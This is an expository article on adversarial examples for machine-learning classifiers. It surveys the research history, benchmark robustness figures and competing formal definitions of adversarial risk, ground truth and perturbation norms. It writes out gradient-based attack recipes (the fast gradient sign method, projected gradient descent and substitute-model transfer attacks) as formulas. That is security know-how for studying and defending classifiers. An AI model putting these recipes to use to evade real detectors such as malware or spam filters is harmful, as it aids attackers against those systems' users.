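# Adversarial examples: how they are defined and classified, and why exact conditions for them are hard to state

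## What adversarial examples are and what an exact condition would have to say

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Typically, the designer takes an input that the model handles correctly and changes it so slightly that a person would not notice. The model then gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers have built adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors and image-recognition systems. Security engineers study them because an attacker may profit from the error, while theorists are interested because one would expect a model that does well on test data to remain correct after such a small change.

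The best-known adversarial example was made from a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added calculated noise too faint to change how the picture looks to the eye, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

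GoogLeNet is a classifier, a function h that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of about 150,000 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one pixel. During training, an algorithm determines h by adjusting the network's internal parameters a little at a time to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct labels on a collection of examples. The ground truth, c, is the function that gives every input its correct label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which h switches from one label to another. The designer of an adversarial example tries to push x across this boundary at a place where the correct label stays the same.

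The added noise is called the perturbation, and it turns the original input x into a new input x'. A norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x'. For the panda, the ℓ∞ size was 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Changes that small, spread over 150,000 numbers, give an ℓ2 distance of about 2.7. The radius, written ε or r, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use.

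### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers made adversarial examples before anyone had a theory of them, by disguising the words that filters penalised and padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) starts the research timeline with *Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on fooling a spam filter.

Early work on evasion covered linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input's numbers with a threshold, and a few closely related classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended this work to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input, including neural networks. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers its "malicious" score fastest.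 Whenever the sample goes beyond a set distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit.

They first tried this on handwritten digits. The attack made a linear classifier classify a 3 as a 7 by changing the image's 784 pixels by a total of at most 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of their combined range. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. They then turned to malware in PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not safely remove them. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

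The failure of an attack is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. In the PDF test, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the attack stalled far from the decision boundary, where the network's score was nearly flat and gave it almost no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known legitimate files, evasion became much more frequent.

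Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in large image networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples" (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). They searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would make a network output a label of their choosing. Barely visible changes made AlexNet, then a leading image network, label several photographs "ostrich". The search succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

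Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations do. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

### Two attacks, and transfer

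The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the image increases. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each change is tiny, but their effects on the loss add up. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions, a causal claim that needs to be tested separately.

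One large step works best if the loss keeps rising in a straight line, and often it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each number in the input to within ε of its original value. Attackers usually run PGD several times from random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

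In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable PGD is by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is an experimental regularity, and they granted that there might be isolated, far worse inputs that PGD does not find.

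Both attacks need the target's gradients, which an outsider may not have. An outsider can often attack without them, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to cause errors in others too, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused 5.9% error in a network of the same design trained on the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%.

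An attacker can exploit this by training a substitute model and attacking that. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 samples, labelled by querying the target, and evaded the target almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge of it. Attacking several substitutes at once also helps. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reproduces a result by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four networks together reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%.

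### How well the best defended classifiers do

Adversarial examples remain a problem for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's internals while others only query it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's figures, collected in July 2026, with the accuracy of the best undefended models. The table gives the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

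| Benchmark | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under such an attack, the best listed model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 25% of the test images, including roughly 18% of the test set that it classified correctly before the attack. Its accuracy of about 75% under attack is real progress from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 against PGD in 2017. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted. These accuracies are also upper limits, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example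 exists, but a stronger attack might still find one where a weaker attack failed.

### Necessary, sufficient, and for which question

Because this weakness is so persistent, people want to know exactly when it must occur and when it cannot. A condition is sufficient for something if it guarantees it, and necessary if the thing cannot occur without it. Being in Paris is sufficient for being in France but not necessary, since one could be in Lyon. Being in France is necessary for being in Paris but, for the same reason, not sufficient. An exact condition is both necessary and sufficient. For example, a whole number is even if and only if its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A single case where adversarial examples occur without the condition shows that it is not necessary, and a single case where the condition holds and none occur shows that it is not sufficient.

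Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The product of these bounds limits how much the whole network can magnify a perturbation. If the product is small and the network's top label leads the runner-up by a clear margin, no small perturbation can switch the label. A small product is therefore sufficient to rule out adversarial examples around such inputs, and a large product is necessary for them to exist. A large product is not sufficient, because a network may never magnify a perturbation by as much as the bound allows. Szegedy and colleagues did find adversarial examples for AlexNet, but the bounds listed for its eight layers, which multiply to nearly 800,000, would not have proved that any exist.

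That condition concerns one given classifier. Claims about "when adversarial examples occur" may be answers to any of four different questions:

- Is this particular input an adversarial example for this classifier?
- Does this classifier have adversarial examples?
- Must every classifier for this task have them?
- Will training produce a classifier that has them?

People run these together constantly, and a condition that settles one can leave the others wide open.

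One confirmed adversarial example shows only that the classifier has at least one. This is a weak finding, because any classifier that uses more than one label on a continuous range of inputs has a decision boundary, and a tiny change to an input right beside the boundary can change its label. If any change of label counts, almost every classifier has an adversarial example. A more useful measure is adversarial risk, the probability that a random input has a successful adversarial example within a given radius. However, a high adversarial risk does not show that a suspect input is adversarial, because a classifier that attackers can reliably fool also makes ordinary mistakes on hard photographs.

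Showing that one classifier is vulnerable does not show that every classifier must be. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% on gradient-sign examples with ε = 0.25. People read digits altered by that much without difficulty, so there is a way to label them correctly, even though this classifier fails. A claim that every classifier must be vulnerable also has to require some minimum accuracy, because a classifier that labels every image "3" never changes its answer at any radius.

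Even if a robust classifier exists for some task, training may never find it. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished early between what a network can represent and what it learns. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a neural network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation. It does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find one, and ordinary training does not require the learned function to be robust.

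In their experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples after ordinary training, while the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% after training on such examples. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The 17.9% was measured with a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might well have produced a higher rate. Even so, the drop is large enough to show that the task need not be the cause of a high error rate after ordinary training.

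Anyone judging a proposed condition should therefore first define what the classifier's answer is compared with and how far the input may change. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", wrote in 2018 that the research community had no standard definition of it, so this step can't be skipped. The next step is to classify the case by what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and by whether the perturbation exploits a real pattern in the data or a quirk of one model. Only then is there something definite to test against one named question of the four. The classifier that always answers "3" shows why the definition has to come first. It has no adversarial examples if success means changing the label, but every unmodified 7 defeats it if success means a wrong label.

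## Deciding what the model's answer is compared with

Suppose a classifier always answers "3", its test set is half 3s and half 7s, and an attacker may alter each image slightly. Whether an attack succeeds depends on which label the classifier's answer is compared with. That label could be the classifier's answer on the original image, the true label of the original image, or the true label of the altered image.

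Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the research literature and gave each a name. In their formulas x is a random input of the kind the classifier will meet, and the risk is the probability that some x' within the radius r succeeds:

- Prediction-change risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ h(x)]
- Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x)]
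- Error-region risk = Pr[some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x')]

Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if the classifier h labels x' differently from x, whether or not either label is correct. Under the corrupted-instance definition, x' is a damaged copy of x, and h should still give it the true label of x. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds if it moves x into the error region, the set of inputs on which h disagrees with the true labelling c.

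An unaltered input counts as an x' at distance zero, so ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. At r = 0, both risks equal the ordinary error rate. The classifier that always answers "3" has a corrupted-instance risk of 50%. Its error-region risk is 50% plus the share of all images that are 3s the attacker can turn into genuine 7s.

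Diochnos and colleagues classify Szegedy and colleagues' definition as prediction change and Mądry and colleagues' as corrupted instance. RobustBench also uses the corrupted-instance definition, since it compares the model's answer on the altered image with the original image's label. So does the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which defines an adversarial example relative to a labelled pair (x, y). Learning theorists use other names. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the radius.

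### Two assumptions that make the definitions agree

The choice makes no difference if two assumptions both hold. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier labels every original input correctly. Then h(x) = c(x), and the first formula becomes the second. The other, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that no change within the radius alters the true label. Then c(x') = c(x), and the second formula becomes the third.

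An accurate image network attacked at a very small radius nearly satisfies both conditions. This is probably why so many papers leave their definition implicit, a practice that Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*.

Both assumptions fail in the following example. The input x is a single number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The true label c(x) is 1 when x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The classifier's boundary is slightly too far to the right, so h(x) is 1 when x is at least 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier is wrong on inputs from 0 up to 0.1, a length of 0.1 out of 2, so its ordinary error rate is 5%. The radius is 0.05.

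| Original input x | h(x) | c(x) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | succeeds at 0.09 | succeeds at 0.09 | succeeds at 0.09 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 1 | succeeds at 0.11 | succeeds unaltered | succeeds unaltered |
| 0.03 | 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds unaltered | succeeds unaltered |
| −0.03 | 0 | 0 | fails | fails | succeeds at 0.01 |
| All vulnerable inputs | | | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
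| Risk | | | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |

The prediction-change definition gives an odd result for the input 0.07. The classifier is wrong there, and moving the input to 0.11 counts as a successful attack even though it makes the answer correct. If an attacker instead starts at −0.03 and moves the input past 0, the true label changes from 0 to 1 but the classifier still answers 0. The unchanged answer counts as robustness under the first two definitions and as a mistake under the error-region definition.

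If the classifier has the right boundary, h equals c everywhere. Inputs within 0.05 of 0 can still cross the boundary, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are each 5%. The error-region risk is 0 at every radius, because a classifier that is always right has no error region.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether certain chosen positions hold an odd or even number of 1s, so flipping any chosen bit switches the true label. At a radius of one bit, a perfect classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%. The two risks can also differ in the opposite direction. If every input in the worked example sat at −0.03, the original faulty classifier would have a corrupted-instance risk of 0 and an error-region risk of 100%. We therefore can't infer anything about one risk from a low value of the other without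 first checking truth proximity.

### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues measured the disagreement on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a string of 100 bits, all strings are equally likely, and distance is the number of flipped bits. The truth c is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 only if certain positions all hold a 1. The classifier h is another monotone conjunction, which an algorithm learns from examples. The researchers compared both the risk at a given radius and the robustness, which is the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed.

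Here |h| and |c| are the numbers of bits that the conjunctions h and c depend on. Prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|). In a random string, on average, half of the |h| relevant bits are 0, and the attacker has to flip all of those to turn the answer from 0 to 1. The small extra term comes from the rare strings that already have answer 1, where one flip is enough to change it. Corrupted-instance robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Whenever h and c differ, error-region robustness lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1.

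The experiments used FIND-S, an old algorithm that starts with all 100 positions and drops a position whenever an example with true label 1 has a 0 there. It was trained on 7,232 random examples, with 500 runs for each size of c, and each learned classifier was attacked on 10,000 new strings. If c depends on 20 or more positions, at most about one string in a million has the label 1. The training set almost never contained such a string, so FIND-S almost always returned a classifier that depends on all 100 positions.

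That classifier seems very robust under the first two definitions, since the attacker needs about 50 flips. Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs only about |c|/2 flips, which is 10 if c has 20 positions. A typical string has 0s in about ten of those 20 positions, and flipping those to 1 makes the true label 1. The classifier answers 1 only for a string of 100 ones, so its answer stays 0 and is now wrong.

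When c depended on eight positions or fewer, FIND-S learned it exactly, so error-region robustness was infinite. For a c that depends on eight positions, the formula for prediction change gives about 4 flips. With a second algorithm, whose classifiers use no more than eight positions, the three measures were nearly equal for every c that depended on 20 positions or more. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on the classifier that training produces as well as on the task.

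These numbers show that the definitions are not interchangeable in general, but 50 flips out of 100 is not a small perturbation, and the numbers don't show how much the definitions differ on photographs. Diochnos and colleagues adopt the error-region definition, the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier is wrong about x', and use it to prove limits that hold for every classifier of random bit strings. They keep the other two as ways to estimate the risk when the true label of x' is unknown. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also adopts the error-region definition for tasks where many inputs lie near the decision boundary, because truth proximity is least plausible there.

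### A stricter, hybrid definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, think the usual definitions count too much. Theirs relies on a reference classifier, such as human vision for images, in the role of c. A perturbation within the radius is adversarial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- h(x) = c(x): the classifier was right about the original.
- c(x') = c(x): the true label has not changed.
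- h(x') ≠ c(x): the classifier is wrong about the new input.

The definition excludes inputs x that the classifier already got wrong, because they say these are standard classification errors that shouldn't be attributed to an attacker. It also excludes cases where the true label changed, since the classifier then had no reason to keep its old answer. In the worked example, only inputs from 0.1 up to 0.15 qualify, so the risk is 2.5%. Diochnos and colleagues describe the definition as a hybrid of corrupted instance and error region, with the ordinary error rate subtracted, which here is 7.5% minus 5%.

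The stricter definition changes the answer to the disputed question of whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. Suggala and colleagues define the true label as the one given by a Bayes optimal classifier, which assigns every input its most probable label. They prove that any classifier that minimises the ordinary error rate plus any fixed multiple of the hybrid risk is itself Bayes optimal, so there is no trade-off at the optimum. Without the requirement that the true label stay the same, the result holds only under a margin condition: the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different optimal label must be zero. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets that condition, a large enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy.

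They checked this on artificial data from two squares with a gap of 2 between them, where 30% of the labels were random noise that no classifier could predict. After training for robustness, the error rate stayed at its minimum of 30% for every radius up to 1, half the gap, but it could rise at larger radii.

The theorem is about the best possible classifier, and a nearly optimal one need not be nearly robust. The same paper constructs linear classifiers whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the minimum but whose hybrid risk is at least 95%. Classifiers can therefore still be vulnerable under the stricter definition.

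A less accurate classifier can have a lower hybrid risk, because the more ordinary mistakes it makes, the fewer inputs remain for the attacker to turn into errors. The classifier that always answers "3" has a hybrid risk of 0, so hybrid risk means little without the ordinary error rate.

### Defining adversarial examples by the attacker's intent

Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example without a formula, as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require an original input, so it doesn't require a perturbation or a radius either. One of Goodfellow's examples is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph counts because Goodfellow looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

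An input designed to fool a model can count as an adversarial example even if the attempt fails. Goodfellow wants to include failed attempts so that people can speak of an error rate on adversarial examples, which would be 100% by definition if only successes counted. The adversarially trained network, for example, misclassified 17.9% of gradient-sign images. All the gradient-sign images count if adversarial examples are defined by intent, but only the misclassified 17.9% count under the formulas.

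This seems right for security work. A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original to stay close to, and a defender wants to count failed attacks. But intent is a fact about an input's history, so one of two identical files could be an accident and the other an attack. An engineer who finds a misread image in a log cannot tell from the pixels whether it was an attack.

The intent-based definition is also of little use for general claims about classifiers. If failed attempts count, every classifier has adversarial examples as soon as somebody tries to make one, so no interesting condition could be necessary or sufficient for having them. Intent helps decide whether a particular input is an adversarial example, but one of the formulas is needed to decide whether a classifier has any, or must have any.

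The formulas require only that a successful x' exists, and an attacker may have no practical way to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built a task where this happens. Every genuine input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. For an altered input that would fool the classifier, a valid signature exists and adding it keeps the change small, but computing it would mean breaking standard cryptography. The classifier is therefore vulnerable under the formulas, even though every realistic attacker fails. The task is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar could protect an image classifier.

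### Who supplies the ground truth

Every definition except prediction change refers to a correct answer. Goodfellow insists that this means an absolute standard of correct behaviour. Human labels may be the best approximation to it for photographs, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and a machine could in principle be harder to fool than a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) supports this with the example of recognising prime numbers. The task has a right answer, but people in a hurry are probably bad at finding it, and nobody would want a model to copy their mistakes. Also, if an error were defined as disagreement with humans, adversarial examples for humans could not exist.

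Elsayed and colleagues added a layer that imitated the blurring of the eye to ten image networks, then computed perturbations that fooled the networks together. The changes were visible, up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps in the main comparison, but a person with time to look would generally still name the right animal or vegetable. The researchers then showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

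Of the 35 people who saw the pets, 29 did worse on the adversarial images than on clean ones. Blurring or clutter could explain that, so the experiment also included images with the same perturbation turned upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse on the adversarial images than on these. In another condition, with changes of up to 40 steps, neither label was correct, and people picked the perturbation's target label more often than chance.

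If the correct label were whatever people reported after a brief look, some of these perturbations would have changed it, and a network that agreed with those people would have made no mistake. To avoid this, Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the clean image and assume that their perturbations do not change the true class. This is the corrupted-instance definition with truth proximity added. They concede that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard than human labelling.

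The labels in a dataset are an even weaker standard, because a photograph can show several things and the dataset names only one. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an attack that cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.31% to 7.96%. Crowd workers then judged the network's new label relevant to the altered picture 22% of the time. Relevance is a lenient test, but some of these apparent errors were acceptable answers.

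The problem may be worse with text, because changing a word can change the meaning. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports that human accuracy fell from 85% on ordinary sentences to 74% on adversarial ones. In 47% of cases, either the tampering was easy to detect or the original label no longer applied.

The choice of standard can by itself settle a theoretical question. Garg and colleagues treat humans as a robust ground truth for images. If they are right, the ground truth c is itself a robust classifier, so no one can prove that every possible image classifier must be vulnerable. A proof that vulnerability is unavoidable would have to be limited to classifiers that a machine can represent or learn.

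### Why error-region risk is hard to measure

Measuring error-region risk requires the true label of every altered input an attacker might try, but datasets contain labels only for the originals. Wang and colleagues choose the corrupted-instance definition for this reason. Goodfellow notes that hand-labelling all the attack images would be slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearby original and pick a radius within which that label should still be correct.

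Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested that shortcut on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255. Their best model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 altered test images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled all of them. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid.

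In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same "mistake" as the model. If people's answers define the truth, the model was right about those images and its answers were wrongly scored as errors. The rest showed no clear object, so c(x') has no agreed value and the error-region formula does not apply. Leaving out all 727 invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered images, assuming they correctly classify every image that the model did.

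The three people all belonged to the research team, so the exact count should be treated with some caution. The result also comes from attacks on an unusually robust model, and earlier work found that such attacks produce images more likely to mislead people. Even so, truth proximity seems to fail for about 7% of the test set at a radius that researchers treat as safe, and that share is no longer negligible for the strongest models.

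More labelled natural examples do not always determine the right answer for inputs that never occur naturally, in which case someone has to specify it. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a task where the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. Natural examples fit both rules equally well, however many one collects. When one of the two bits is flipped, the rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong on that input under at least one of them. Whichever classifier training returns therefore has an error-region risk of at least 50% at a radius of one bit under one of the two rules.

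### Which of two neighbours is the adversarial one

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, define an adversarial example as a misclassified neighbour of a correctly classified input. They ask whether a misclassified original with a correctly classified neighbour is itself an adversarial example relative to that neighbour. They regard this as an ambiguity and keep the definition.

The inputs 0.07 and 0.11 in the worked example are such a pair. The classifier is wrong about 0.07 and right about 0.11. The prediction-change definition is symmetric, so under it each point is an adversarial example for the other. Under the definition of Mu and Lim, and under the hybrid one, 0.07 is an adversarial example if someone reached it from 0.11, but an ordinary error if it turned up by itself in the test set. Neither of these two definitions ever counts 0.11 as adversarial, because the classifier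 gets it right.

Under these formulas, whether an input is an adversarial example depends on both the classifier and the original input it is compared with. Anyone judging a single suspicious image therefore has to identify the original it came from. If nobody knows the original, the formulas can establish only that the classifier is wrong about the image, and whether to call it adversarial depends on evidence of intent.

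### When adversarial risk is a well-defined number

A risk is a probability, and probability theory assigns probabilities only to sets that are regular enough, called measurable sets. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, ask when the corrupted-instance risk is well defined in this sense. For a classifier with two labels, this risk is the probability that a random input lies within r of the region where the classifier would give it the wrong label. Calculating it requires enlarging that region by r on all sides. The Borel sets are the standard family of measurable sets, but enlarging a Borel set can produce a set outside that family.

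Pydi and Jog prove that the risk is well defined for every Borel decision region, even when the enlarged region is not itself Borel. The enlarged region always belongs to a slightly larger family of sets, and any probability distribution extends to that family. For inputs that are lists of real numbers, they extend the result to all Lebesgue-measurable regions, a wider class. The measurability problem never arises for a network whose score varies continuously, because its decision regions are open or closed. It matters for proofs about all possible classifiers, and according to Pydi and Jog, neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

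They also compare different ways of modelling the attacker. The attacker may choose the worst x' for each input separately, commit in advance to a rule that sends each input to a point at most r away, or shift the whole distribution of inputs so that no part of it moves further than r. For two labels and a Borel decision region, all of these give the same risk. For other loss functions, they give the same risk under a mild continuity condition, and an attacker who picks x' at random then does no better than one who follows a fixed rule.

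One common formulation can give a different result, because it counts an input as vulnerable if its distance from the wrong region is at most r, even if no point of the region is within reach. In the worked example, the input 0.15 is at distance exactly 0.05 from the region where h answers 0. That region excludes its endpoint, 0.1, so an attacker who can move the input by at most 0.05 cannot reach it. When inputs are spread smoothly, the difference disappears because a single point has probability zero. It would matter if many inputs were exactly 0.15.

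These equivalences all hold within the corrupted-instance family, and they don't justify replacing corrupted-instance risk with prediction-change or error-region risk. Pydi and Jog point out that corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. The worked example has no gap between its labels, so no classifier has zero corrupted-instance risk at any positive radius, even though the perfect classifier has zero error-region risk at every positive radius.

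## Deciding how far an input may be changed

An altered input can safely keep the original's label only if the two inputs are close enough. This depends on the radius and the norm used to measure it.

### Copying labels to nearby inputs

Goodfellow calls this copying "label propagation". The aim is to test the classifier on as many inputs as possible, so the radius should be as large as it can be without changing the correct label. Goodfellow considers it a misconception that perturbations should be small so that nobody notices them.

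A good norm for this purpose is small for harmless changes and large for changes that alter the label. Goodfellow compared four norms on MNIST, excluding 1s because many of them look like 7s. MNIST images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

| | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest two digits of different classes | 63 | 19.9 | 2.83 | 0.76 |
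| A 4 and the same 4 with uniform random noise | 784 | 116 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Adding noise to one image of a 4 leaves it a 4 but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 4.8, while the dataset contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. For that second 4, an ℓ2 radius large enough to allow the noise would also allow a 9. The ℓ∞ norm orders the two cases correctly, with a distance of 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 between the 4 and the 9. Turning a 4 into a 9 takes large changes to a minority of the pixels, and a limit on the change to each pixel stops the attacker from fully drawing or erasing a stroke.

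This test uses one kind of noise, and Goodfellow grants that ℓ0 and ℓ1 do better on other examples. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation or shift of an image, yet it can be very large in these norms, including ℓ∞. For example, moving a digit one pixel to the left puts ink where there was none, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 rules it out. Outside vision, pixel-style norms may not be suitable at all. For malware, Goodfellow would rather allow any change to the code that preserves what the program does.

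### Why one radius is both too small and too large

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If the test's radius, the largest change it allows, is greater than ε*(x), some allowed input x' has a new true label, and a test that keeps x's label for x' counts the correct answer as an error. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the test leaves out some larger changes that also preserve the true label, and the classifier may fail on those.

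Setting the radius just below ε*(x) for every x would avoid the first error but usually not the second. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labelling if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Otherwise, some input x is further from an input x₁ with the same label than from an input x₂ with a different label, so any radius around x that includes x₁ also includes x₂.

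Changes of the same size can affect a photograph differently. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The fruit was still recognisable after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned the picture into one of a different class.

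Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because someone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could label any new input correctly by finding its nearest example. Researchers have trained networks to imitate human judgements of similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues note that these learned distances have adversarial examples too.

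A radius that is too large already distorts benchmark results. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images altered within the standard radius of 8/255 no longer fit their labels. They also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs, and the curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, however much computing power is used for training. They estimate that people's accuracy is close to this, so much of the remaining 10% is probably due to flaws in the test.

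### When the label changes and the answer does not

A classifier that scores well at too large a radius keeps its answer on some changed inputs whose true label is now different. These inputs are called invariance-based adversarial examples. Moving −0.03 to 0.01 in the worked example produced one.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. The researchers built an image network that can also run backwards, turning its final numbers into a picture. Only 1,000 of those numbers, the class scores, affect the answer. They took the class scores from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based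 search found similar failures in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

With no limit on size, the definition takes in ordinary mistakes. If a classifier labels one 8 correctly and misreads some unaltered 3 as an 8, then the 3 is an invariance-based example relative to the 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require all of the following:

- h(x) = c(x): the classifier was right about the original.
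- h(x') = h(x): its answer has not changed.
- c(x') ≠ c(x), and x' still has a valid label, so an unreadable smudge does not count.
- x' is within the radius of x.

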